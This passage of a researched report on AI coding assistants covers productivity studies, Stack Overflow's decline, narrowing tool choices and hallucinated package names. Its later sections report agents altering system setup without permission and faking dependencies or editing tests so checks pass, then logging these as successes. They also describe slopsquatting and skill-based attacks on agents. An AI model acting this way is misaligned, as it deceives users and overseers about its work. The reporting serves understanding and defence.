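| Web development | JavaScript, HTML | −31% | Weak |
| Systems programming | C, Rust | −50% | Significant |
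| Scientific computing | MATLAB, R | +122% | Not significant |
| Setting up and running software | Dockerfile, PowerShell | −13% | Not significant |
| Templates and markup | TeX, Jinja | +66% | Not significant |
| Specialised | Solidity, Swift | −65% | Significant |

They conclude that ChatGPT helps most with languages that are technically complex, poorly documented or quick to change, and that developers can manage without it where official documentation and online communities are good. This is plausible, but they did not measure the quality of the documentation. Two of the three types that fell also don't fit the explanation well, because HTML and JavaScript have many beginner tutorials and C has had good manuals for decades.

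The rises in the table don't show that developers did as well without ChatGPT, let alone better. Few people take up a new scientific language in a given month, so the estimate for MATLAB and R is compatible with anything from a large fall to an enormous rise. When Bonabi and colleagues repeated the analysis for all developers, only the specialised languages showed a significant fall, of 29.8%.

Bonabi and colleagues also found that reviews of other people's code, fault reports and discussions did not change significantly during Italy's ChatGPT ban, but were 9.6% above their earlier level after it ended. They count the increase as a benefit of ChatGPT and suggest that its return freed up time for helping others. But Italian developers already had ChatGPT before the ban, so its return doesn't explain why they did more than before.

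Kreitmeir and Raschky's earlier study of the same ban compared the four days before it with the four days after it began. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' output, and less experienced developers improved. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short for software work, which goes through cycles of design, testing and feedback. That can't fully explain the difference between the results, because their own weekly figures show a fall of about 8% in the first week and no significant fall in the second or third. Both studies mainly counted activity, and ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban started, so they are better evidence of how people had begun to use it than of what developers would lose now.

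### Answers that come with links

In all the comparisons so far, the models answered from training or from what the user gave them. Products that search the web and run code should avoid some of the errors that Kabir and colleagues counted. Running the code exposes calls to functions that do not exist, and opening a linked page would provide the information that ChatGPT lacked in the logout question. Searching does less to fix misunderstood questions, though Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models cope better with bad wording. A repeat of the 517-question test would probably find an error rate well below 52%, though how far below is unknown.

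A page cited in a model's answer may not support the statement it is linked to. If an answer has ten linked statements and each link independently has a 95% chance of supporting its statement, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Someone checking a model's answer usually needs to open fewer than ten pages. If a model tells a clinic manager that a free solver comes with a worked example on nurse rotas, and links to it, the manager needs to open only that page. Links are useful mainly because they make answers easier to check. Ten of the 12 programmers in Kabir's study stressed that people should verify ChatGPT's answers before using them, and participants asked for links to official documentation to help with this.

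People may not open the links in a model's answer. In the small study by Guan and Wang, which used non-technical topics, students read fewer documents with Bing's search-backed Copilot than with ordinary Bing. They sorted what they found with ordinary search into labelled groups, but with Copilot they mostly highlighted the useful parts of its answer and dropped the rest.

### The Erdős problems

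In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved the problem. GPT-5 had found papers that contained solutions, and Weil deleted the post.

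The announcement was wrong as a claim about proving theorems, but it was an impressive example of searching for existing solutions, because the person who maintained the list had not known about these papers. Old papers may state a problem in different terms, or solve it on the way to another result, so a search for the problem's name can miss them. An expert can check whether a paper proves the result much faster than they could find the paper. The clinic manager also needs help finding existing solutions.

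The episode doesn't show how often such searches succeed. Ten finds are useful however many attempts they took, but people who rely on a model also need to know how likely a solution is to exist when the model finds none. Suppose that 20 out of 100 problems have forgotten solutions and a model finds 80% of them. It finds 16 and misses 4, and the other 80 problems are unsolved. When the model finds nothing, the chance that a solution exists is 4 in 84, or about 5%. If the model finds only 30% of the solutions, it misses 14, and the chance is 14 in 94, or about 15%. A model's failure to find a tool for a job therefore deserves as much caution as a recommendation.

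Models have since proved major open results, so it would now be wrong to conclude from the episode that they can only look things up. In October 2026, OpenAI's models settled the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Such proofs make searching the literature more important, because a program such as Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new.

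### The decline of Stack Overflow

Models now compete with a forum that has almost stopped receiving questions. In the counts that Cornelißen reports, new questions fell by an average of 0.6% a month between March 2014 and ChatGPT's release, and by about 10% a month from then until September 2026. If the earlier rate of decline had continued, users would have posted about 82,000 questions that September instead of 969.

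Da Silva and colleagues cite several earlier papers that noticed falling activity before chatbots were available, and their own counts show what happened next.

| | July to November 2022 | After ChatGPT's release, to May 2023 | November 2023 to May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers posted | 543,533 | 425,391 | 202,326 |
| Questions with an accepted answer | 212,775 | 157,187 | 78,262 |
| Active users classed as respondents | 62,007 | 56,517 | 31,901 |

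The number of questions fell by 48% between the second period and the third, and the number with an accepted answer fell by about as much. A question asked in early 2024 was therefore almost as likely to get an accepted answer as one asked a year earlier, at roughly one in four, so by this measure the site had not yet become worse at answering.

The fall was uneven at first. Questions about ggplot2, a charting library, and Spring Boot, a Java framework, did not decline significantly in the first months after ChatGPT's release. A year later, questions had fallen for every leading language, framework and library that the researchers examined. Of the 24,564 topic labels that appeared in all three periods, only 656 became steadily more common, and one of the four busiest of those was for OpenAI's API.

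Two studies cited by Bonabi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT replaced forums for some kinds of question more than others. Burtch and colleagues found that its arrival reduced questions on Stack Overflow but not on Reddit, a general discussion site. Quinn and Gutt found that users of a knowledge-sharing site became less active, while their questions grew more complex. This fits with Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, in which most respondents said they visit less often for simple questions.

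Da Silva and colleagues read a sample of questions on the forum that mentioned ChatGPT, and the usual reason for asking was that its suggestions had not worked. One user asked how to attach time zones to a set of dates and included ChatGPT's solution. Someone replied with a different solution and warned that the library ChatGPT had used was out of date. A forum can provide this kind of correction only while people who know about such changes still read the questions.

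It is harder to establish whether those people are leaving than to show that questions have fallen. Amir (2026) writes in *Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival*, a TechRadar article, that research shows experts and other contributors abandoning online communities. In the Montreal counts, 12,550 of the 62,007 respondents active before ChatGPT's release were still answering questions in the months after it, so about 80% had stopped, at least for a time. But 43,967 others who had not been answering before were now doing so, which suggests that most people answer questions only now and then. Without a similar count from before ChatGPT, nobody can say how much of that turnover was normal. The counts also give someone who answered one question the same weight as an expert who answered hundreds.

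## Whether suggestions widen or narrow the options considered

Readers of a forum thread can compare several people's suggestions, including ones they would not have thought of themselves. A language model may offer one person more options than a thread would, but if it offers everybody the same ones, people as a group may try fewer.

Suppose 100 clinic managers each know two ways of making a rota, and 30 different ways between them. A model then suggests the same five of those 30 to everyone. Each manager has more to choose from, but if they all choose from the model's list, the clinics will use at most five methods. No one will be using the other 25, finding their faults and improving them.

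Developers in Italy took up fewer new programming languages while ChatGPT was banned there, which is weak evidence that models widen individual choice. Most other research has measured how similar the models' suggestions are.

### Favourite libraries and languages

Models often choose a tool because it is common, even where the job doesn't need it. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models that are now old, released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote three solutions to each of 525 Python tasks whose descriptions did not name the library used in the reference solution.

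Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks, although more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads. The reference solutions used a similar number, 34. The models' use of NumPy, a library for calculating with large sets of numbers, is a clearer sign of narrowness. At least one of the eight models used it in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not need it, and individual models used it in 76 to 165 of them.

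The instructions required the models to use at least one external library, and NumPy was an easy way to comply. But when Twist and colleagues made this requirement optional or removed it for two of the models, the most common libraries remained about as common. Only an instruction to use Python's built-in tools unless an external library was strictly necessary made a clear difference.

The researchers also asked the models for initial code for five projects that would normally run better in a faster language, such as C++ or Rust. Python was the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model used Rust. Python is a reasonable choice for a quick first draft, but three of the five requests explicitly asked for high performance or low delay.

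When Twist and colleagues asked the same models to rank languages for these projects, the top-ranked language was the one the model used most in only 7 of the 40 cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, ranked C++ first and Python fifth for a trading platform, but wrote the platform in Python all 100 times. Someone who asks only for code may therefore never hear about the option the model would have recommended.

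### What coding agents choose

Agents can install a tool as well as suggest it, so the tools they choose most often matter more. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), a study for the firm Amplifying, gave Anthropic's coding agent open-ended requests such as "add user authentication" in four small starter projects. It ran each of 100 prompts three times on each of three Claude models, in every project that suited the prompt. Of the 2,430 responses, 2,073 had an identifiable main choice.

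| Job | Most frequent choice | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests and releases automatically | GitHub Actions | 152 of 162 (94%) |
| Taking payments | Stripe | 64 of 70 (91%) |
| Ready-made buttons, forms and menus | shadcn/ui | 64 of 71 (90%) |
| Hosting a JavaScript web application | Vercel | 86 of 86 (100%) |
| Turning features on for some users only | Its own solution | 55 of 80 (69%) |
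| Logging users in | Its own solution | 52 of 109 (48%) |

Claude Code built its own solution at least once in 12 of the 20 categories. Ong and Vikati call this their biggest finding, but custom solutions made up only 252 of the 2,073 choices (12%). They were the most common choice in three categories: the two in the table and live updates, where they made up 15 of the 72 choices.

The chance that two projects get the same tool is the sum of the squares of each tool's share of the choices, as it is for two people using the same word. For running tests and releases, Claude Code chose GitHub Actions 93.8% of the time and one rival the other 6.2%, so the chance is 0.938² + 0.062², or about 88%.

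Responses recommended an average of 0.7 to 1.0 alternatives to the main choice, depending on the model, but gave them less space. When one user asked where to deploy a project, the reply gave reasons and a command for Vercel, and only about a line for each of two rivals.

Amplifying has a commercial interest in making agents' choices seem important. Its report calls these results "competitive intelligence" and advises companies on what to do if agents don't choose their products. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't tell whether a tool's high share reflects its quality or how often it appears in training data. They also didn't measure what programmers would have chosen for the same projects, and many might have picked GitHub Actions too.

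Models sometimes choose newer tools over older ones. In one project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, a tool for working with databases, in 79% of its answers and its newer rival Drizzle in the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle every time. There were at most 15 answers per model, but the example suggests that many projects could switch tools when their developers move to a newer model.

Using agents from different companies widens the range of answers somewhat. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compares Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex on 12 categories. The two had the same top choice in seven, and in six of those it was to build a custom solution. Some of the differences match which company owns the tool. Claude Code chose Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic had bought, in 63% of its answers, against 13% for Codex. Codex chose Statsig, which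 OpenAI had bought, for 27% of requests about switching features on and off, while Claude Code never did. Amplifying warns that these gaps are only correlations, since differences in training data or documentation could also produce them.

A more controlled test, reported in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It covered 20 jobs, such as translating text or storing files, for which several cloud companies offer comparable services. It compared ten models linked to Google, OpenAI/Microsoft, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba with three from companies that sell none of these services. Six of the ten used their own company's services significantly more often than the comparison models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When seven of the linked models built whole projects as agents, all seven favoured their own company's services, by up to 39.2 points.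 The test measured only what the code contained, so it doesn't show whether any company intended this.

Agents working on existing software use many more libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found 3,988 different external libraries in 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to 1,832 public projects. But the projects' human developers had probably chosen most of these libraries already, since only 1.3% of the changes added a new library to a project. Outside Amplifying's small set of projects, it's still unclear how varied agents' choices are when they start from nothing.

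### More good ideas, but more alike

Experiments outside programming have measured both how good individual ideas are and how varied they are as a group. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared ideas from people and from GPT-4 for new products that college students might buy for under $50. Potential customers rated how likely they would be to buy each one. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the human ones to be in the top 10%, but they were also closer to one another in meaning. The researchers found the same loss of variety when they reanalysed three earlier studies.

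*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case in which all the human ideas for a toy were distinct from one another, but only 6% of ChatGPT's were. The review also reports that, across 67.9 million research papers, AI methods were associated with gains for individual scientists but less variety overall. Many of those methods were older forms of machine learning rather than language models.

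Terwiesch and colleagues explain that the quality of the best idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and how much their quality varies. Suppose that people's ideas average 50 points with a standard deviation of 20, and a model's average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. If quality follows a bell curve and the ideas are independent, the best of ten human ideas scores about 50 + 1.54 × 20 = 81 on average, and the best of ten model ideas 60 + 1.54 × 10 = 75. The best of 100 model ideas scores about 60 + 2.51 × 10 = 85. Generating more ideas can therefore make up for the model's smaller variation in quality, but only if somebody can pick out the best one. Near-duplicates reduce the gain from extra ideas because they tend to succeed or fail together.

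Variety falls further as more people use the same system. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that AI help improved individual work and reduced effort, but variety across the group declined as adoption grew.

The effect also depends on what people use the model for. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked people to write metaphors alone, with ideas from a model, or with a model helping only to explain their own ideas. They measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others, so a higher figure means less variety. For native English speakers, the figure was 0.421 without AI, 0.457 with AI ideas and 0.426 with AI explanations. Metaphors written with AI ideas earned better ratings, so a person writing for a prize would have reason to use a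 model's ideas even though everyone's metaphors become more alike.

These results may exaggerate the problem for technical work. There is no correct toy or metaphor, so similar ideas are a loss. If only two methods can handle a rota, a model should suggest the same two to everybody. Similar suggestions are a greater loss when several methods would work and nobody yet knows which is best.

Design fixation means getting stuck on one line of thinking while designing. Generative AI might free people from it by showing them something new, or cause it by giving them an attractive first idea. *Inkspire* (2025), which presents a sketching tool for designers, notes that recent experiments have had conflicting results on which happens. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) applies the term to AI systems, whose outputs can also repeat the same ideas.

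### Improving the wrong approach

People can also narrow the search themselves by asking about a method instead of the problem. Programmers call this the XY problem, in which somebody wants X, believes Y is the way to get it, and asks only about Y. The clinic manager might ask a model to fix a spreadsheet formula that highlights clashing shifts, then return with the next formula. The model might fix each one correctly without ever mentioning a constraint solver.

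This can waste more time than a wrong answer would. Suppose the spreadsheet takes the manager 180 minutes a fortnight, and each of six improvements cuts the remaining time by a tenth. The rota then takes 180 × 0.9⁶, or about 96 minutes. A solver might take four hours to set up and ten minutes a fortnight to run and check. Over a year, the improved spreadsheet takes about 41 hours and the solver just over eight, including setup. Testing each formula would not reveal this difference, because every formula works.

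Stolovitz's complaint that ChatGPT agrees with any premise describes a similar fault, but it is one person's experience. A possible explanation is that the model could give a better answer if the request were worded differently. In the ranking experiment by Twist and colleagues, the model used the usual language when asked to write a program, but suggested better ones when asked to compare languages.

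Catal and colleagues also gave three models a starting point that used a particular company's service. Later parts of the project could have used any company's services, but mostly used the same company's. This is often sensible, since one supplier means one account and one bill. But a poor first choice, whether the user's or the agent's, can spread through the rest of a project.

Models don't always accept the starting point. In 136 of the responses that Ong and Vikati collected, Claude Code asked clarifying questions without choosing a tool. For example, before setting up a system for background tasks, it asked how many tasks the user expected. In Amplifying's comparison of agents, a user asked which program should run a JavaScript project and whether anything was faster than the current one. Codex advised keeping the current one, while Claude Code chose Bun. None of these experiments measured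 how often models improve a poor method without mentioning a better one.

### When the popular choice is right

Popular tools are often the right choice because many people have already found their faults, they are well documented, and a future employee will probably know how to use them. Twist and colleagues accept that well-established libraries often lead to more reliable code. A manager who wants a working rota has little to gain from an obscure tool, and the wider need for variety isn't a good reason to pick one.

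Models also work better with popular tools. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.8% on the first attempt in Python, but only 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket, two much less common languages. Someone relying on the model to write and repair code therefore has a good reason to choose Python, even if Erlang would suit the job slightly better.

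Gu and colleagues worry that developers will choose the tools that models handle well, write more code with them, and so give future models more examples to learn from. The "Matthew effect" in their title is the tendency for the rich to get richer. They measured how well models performed, not what developers then adopted, and they accept that how to separate the effect of AI from the advantages popular tools already had is still an open question. Drizzle's rise over Prisma in Ong and Vikati's results shows that a newer tool can still become a model's usual choice. The puzzle results also come from models that are now well behind the best, so the gap between languages may have changed.

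Widespread use of the same tool also concentrates risk. Suppose that 1,000 projects each need a library, and every library has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If all the projects use one library, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 are affected. If they divide equally among five libraries with independent flaws, an average of 50 projects a year are still affected, but the chance that all 1,000 are affected is about one in three million. Each project faces the same risk either way, so its developers have no reason to consider the difference. Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, point out that when an agent favours certain libraries, their benefits and risks spread across many projects, sometimes without the agent telling the user that it has added a library.

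The argument for popular tools doesn't apply to every choice agents make. In the Python project, Claude Code always assembled its own login system from smaller libraries instead of using an established service. A custom system may suit a small project and avoids a subscription, but fewer people will have tested it, and a hidden mistake in a login system can do serious harm.

### Getting a wider range of answers

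The simplest remedy is to ask a model to compare options before it starts. Twist and colleagues repeated the language test with GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Coder. In one version, the models first had to rank the best languages for the project, and in two others they had to think through or double-check their choice. The top-ranked language was then the most used in 23 of 30 cases, compared with 3 of 10 without these instructions. When GPT-4o-mini had to rank languages first, it wrote the trading platform in C++ every time. Increasing the models' randomness had much less effect.

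Naming the alternatives in the request doesn't always help. Catal and colleagues gave models documentation for services from several companies, and the models still favoured their own company's services. Removing a service from the list greatly reduced how often the models chose it, so this may work better for a user who suspects such a bias.

Stating constraints should help because a model cannot account for a requirement that nobody mentions. A manager who says the clinic has no budget and nobody who can program will rule out some of the usual answers. In product design, Terwiesch and colleagues found that adding randomly chosen constraints to requests increased the variety of ideas. Developers can give coding agents standing instructions, such as "prefer existing libraries", but according to Lulla and Zhang, no controlled experiment had tested how these affect the choice between writing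 code and importing a library. They have registered a plan to test this with Claude Code and Codex.

In the product study, asking models from different companies also produced more variety. But different models may still choose the same options. The eight models that Twist and colleagues tested used the same three libraries most often, and Claude Code and Codex made the same choice in most of Amplifying's categories. A second model is therefore useful for finding an extra option, but if both models suggest the same option, that is weak evidence that it is best.

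Asking for many more suggestions also widens the range of options. Terwiesch and colleagues found that 1,000 ideas from a model covered almost as much ground as human ideas, though the model still had difficulty reaching some areas that people had explored. Few people want to read 1,000 suggestions, so this works best where a program can score them, as in program search.

It is less clear whether a model can replace a varied group of people by imitating them. Terwiesch and colleagues increased variety by having the model answer as different invented people. Dong and Yakura gave models personas based on their participants' real backgrounds, but even the best model produced only 75.3% as much variety as the people who wrote without AI. The two teams used different tasks and measures, which may explain why their results differ.

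People can also think of options before they see the model's. In the metaphor experiment, variety fell when the model supplied the ideas, but there was no detectable fall when people came up with their own idea first. A manager could list every method that colleagues at other clinics use, then ask the model what is missing and whether any of its suggestions would make the spreadsheet unnecessary.

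## How often plausible answers are wrong, and whether people notice

A longer list of options helps only if the options are real. Models sometimes recommend software packages that nobody has published, and researchers have measured this error closely because they can look up each name in the registry. Other errors are harder to count because a program can run normally and still expose private data or depend on a tool that its author abandoned years ago. A scheduling program can also break a rule only when one rota follows another.

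### From a suggestion to malware

A package install command downloads whatever the registry holds under the name typed. If no package has that name, the command fails and the programmer loses a few minutes.

Attackers can exploit language models' habit of suggesting packages that don't exist by registering the invented names. PyPI and npm let anyone with an email address publish a package, and neither reviews first uploads. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes how an attack would work. The attacker asks a model many programming questions, collects the package names that don't exist, and publishes malicious packages under those names. Later, somebody else asks a similar question and the model suggests the same name. Because the package now exists, the install command works and the attacker's code runs on that person's computer. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting",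 after typosquatting, in which attackers register common misspellings of popular packages.

Someone trying to fix a fault can fall for a made-up package name. In *Slopsquatting*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Park describes asking OpenAI's Deep Research for a simple web application. The code crashed because a package was missing, and ChatGPT suggested a command to install it. The package's name combined that of a real web framework with the words "reverse proxy", but PyPI had no such package. Running the code exposed the fault, but the suggested command would have installed malware if an attacker had already registered a malicious package under that name.

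Invented names also spread when people copy them. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, reports that 237 GitHub repositories told AI agents to install react-codeshift, an npm package that had never existed. A model had made up the name, and people had copied, forked and translated the instruction files that contained it, apparently without looking it up. Eriksen registered the name in January 2026 before an attacker could, and the empty package began to receive downloads.

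### How often models invent packages

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) is the standard 2024 measurement of how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. The study had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code in response to Stack Overflow questions and to requests based on descriptions of popular packages. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

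Churilov, an independent researcher, asked five newer models the same questions in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November.

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with at least one invented package | Answers declined or without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
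| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The share of answers is lower than the share of mentions because the models named fewer than one package per answer on average.

Commercial models had therefore improved little on this measure in two years, while DeepSeek, the one open model in the test, had caught up with them. The comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked each model which packages its code needed, whereas Churilov took names from install commands and import lines. None of the five models is among the strongest now available. All five answered without looking anything up.

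Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, which are now withdrawn. They relied on lists of packages from 2025, so they counted newer packages as invented. They also treated some correct code as an error. For example, a Python programmer installs the image-processing package opencv-python but writes "import cv2", so a check for a package called cv2 would wrongly flag the program. Correcting these and smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

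All five models invented 104 package names in common, down from 127 in the earlier versions. These account for about 42% of all mentions of invented names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering relatively few of these names. Finding them is also cheap, as Churilov's run cost about $1,160. However, outsiders can't register all of them, because PyPI blocks some and others on npm belong to organisations that control every name with a particular prefix.

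Of the 2,282 names that did not exist when the models suggested them, people had registered 25 (about 1%) six months later. npm removed one of these packages because it contained malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. If the models suggested the removed package as often as the average invented name, it made up roughly one in 50,000 package mentions in the test. The true risk may be higher, because some of the 22 may also be malicious and an attacker would choose the most common names.

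Churilov also accidentally published the list of shared names, which stayed online for six months. The published names did not attract registrations at a higher rate than the others (1 of 104, against 24 of 2,178), but the test was so small that it could reliably detect only a rise as large as from 1% to about 10%. Package names that previously hosted malware may be more dangerous. The models suggested at least 23 such names, and the registries had already removed the malware.

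The rate of invented packages also varies with the programming language. All five models invented more package names in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. In *Importing Phantoms* (2025), GPT-4o invented packages in response to 3.5% of requests for Python code and 11% of requests for Rust, a less common language.

### What looking a name up can fix

Churilov did not test agents that search the web, which would probably do better. Park compared 11 models on 100 web-development tasks, then gave coding agents the ten tasks with the worst results. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex roughly halved the number of invented package names. The code editor Cursor, with tools for live web searches and current documentation, did better still, but some errors remained. Some of these were names of real packages in another language's registry, which the search results had mentioned. The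 models date from 2025, and results from ten difficult tasks are weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use.

Giving a model data from the package registry does not always reduce how often it invents package names. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested eight small open models in four languages. Registry data lowered the rate of invented names in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. Across the Python tests, it cut the rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. When requests already contained invented names, rates rose by up to 45 percentage points. Someone who copies a wrong name from an old forum post into a question may therefore get more wrong names back.

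Invented names in install commands can be prevented entirely. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that monitors a model as it writes such a command and blocks every fragment that could not lead to a name on an approved list. This cut the rate of invented names to zero on all five models tested and added at most 0.3 seconds to each reply.

A name on the list can still be the wrong one, and a list copied from the registry can include packages that attackers have already registered. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested small models that people can run on their own computers. Their detector flagged 179 package recommendations as suspect. Half of the names were on PyPI, so looking names up would have identified only the other half. The detector judged the existing packages by their names and registry details, and Raj and Sahu did not confirm that any contained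 malware. They also designed about a third of the requests to provoke mistakes.

A package can exist and not be malicious but still be the wrong one. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a Python tool to extract tables from PDF files. A model may suggest tabula, which is on PyPI but formats tables as plain text and was last released in November 2012. The right package is tabula-py. Both packages install, so the user finds out only when the program fails.

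Anyone installing an unfamiliar package should therefore read its registry page, not just check that the page exists. The number of maintainers and whether the package links to its source code on GitHub together provided 82% of the information that Raj and Sahu's detector used. An attacker could fake both, so a link from the official documentation of a tool the user already trusts is stronger evidence.

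Agents face a similar risk when they download other things. According to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), attackers can predict which false names models will give to popular code repositories and "skills" (packaged instructions for agents), and register those names in advance. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports that for newly popular resources, the worst case, models invented names in up to 85% of requests to copy a repository and 100% of skill installations. An agent that downloads a skill may follow the instructions inside it, and the researchers used this to run their own commands through several widely used coding assistants.

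### Code that runs and is still wrong

Suppose a model writes the clinic manager a rota script that handles one fortnight at a time. The script stops anyone from working an early shift after a late one within the fortnight, but it doesn't check who worked late on the last day of the previous rota. The manager checks each grid with formulas and finds no mistakes. Occasionally, a nurse finishes late on the last Sunday of one rota and starts early on the first Monday of the next, and neither the script nor the formulas detect it because both cover only one grid at a time.

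More thorough tests find many errors of this kind. In 2023 EvalPlus, a set of programming tests, expanded an existing collection of exercises to about 80 times as many test cases. The new cases included unusual inputs, and GPT-4's score for the same programs fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and newer ones do much better on exercises like these.

Security flaws are harder to notice because a program with a flaw can do everything the user asked. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had models write the server side of web applications, tested whether the applications worked, and then attacked them. The best model, OpenAI's o1, produced working code for about 60% of the tasks. On average, the researchers could break into around half of the programs that passed the functional tests.

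Veracode's *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* found security flaws in 45% of the code that more than 100 models wrote for 80 tasks. Newer models wrote code that was more likely to run but no more likely to be secure. Veracode chose tasks in which a known type of flaw was possible, so the 45% does not apply to code in general. Veracode sells security testing, and the models it tested are more than a year old.

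Agents can make unwanted changes even when they complete the task. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. In tasks that involved running system commands, up to 53% of runs altered the computer's setup without permission, for example by installing packages. A test that checks only whether the task was completed would miss these changes.

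An agent can also make a test pass by faking what the test needs. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student project at Uppsala University, Matter (2026) gave agents software they could not set up properly because it required a package on a server they could not access. The honest response was to report this. The SetupX system, running on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, instead wrote a stand-in for the missing package so that the tests passed. It did this in all 16 runs with no rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with an explicit rule against it. The systems mostly recorded these runs as successes.

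In another of Matter's tests, a program had to verify a digital signature with a secret key that the agent did not have. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then invented one and changed the expected signature in the test to match. Anyone who saw only the test result would have believed the security check worked.

### What people catch

The programmers in Kabir's study missed 39% of ChatGPT's incorrect answers, and security flaws may be even harder to notice. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant based on an early OpenAI model wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their requests wrote code with fewer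 flaws.

*Lost at C* (2022) found a much smaller problem in an experiment where 58 students wrote a small program in C. Those with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. Both studies used models from before ChatGPT, so neither shows how secure code written with a current model would be. The false confidence that Perry and colleagues found depends less on the model, because a program with a hidden flaw looks the same as one without it.

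People who rely on agents see even less of the work. Matter cites DeployBench, a test in which agents had to set up software well enough to run an experiment from a research paper. In 102 of the 181 recorded failures, the agent stopped too early, after checks that did not fully test the task. A user who read only the agent's final message would have believed the software was ready.

The choice of check matters as much as whether someone carries it out. In a comparison by SetupX's developers, 90% of software projects passed an automatic scan for missing packages, but only 38% passed when the developers tried to load the packages. Someone who ran the scan every time would still have missed most of the faults.

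### Why models guess

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. It can learn facts that follow patterns, such as the rules of spelling, but patterns don't help with an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, that hardly appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Package names are also partly arbitrary, so this could explain some of the invented ones.

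Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Suppose two models can correctly answer the same 60 of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets four of them right. The guessing model scores 64 and the first model 60, so the guessing model ranks higher despite giving 36 wrong answers. Developers who want a high ranking therefore have a reason to train models to guess.

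Kalai and colleagues would change the scoring of existing tests. Each question would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right would then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, so the guessing model scores 64 − 108 = −44 and the honest one still scores 60. The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, as in the rule for deciding when to ask a model.

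Better scoring would probably not remove every invented package, because some of these names are not really guesses, and a model that has learned a wrong name may have no uncertainty to report. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The name never came back in 39% of cases, which suggests a guess, but it came back every time in 43%. Liu and colleagues give an example of how a model could learn such a mistake. Python programs import Google's Protocol Buffers as google.protobuf, so a model may suggest installing "google-protobuf", although the package on PyPI is called protobuf.

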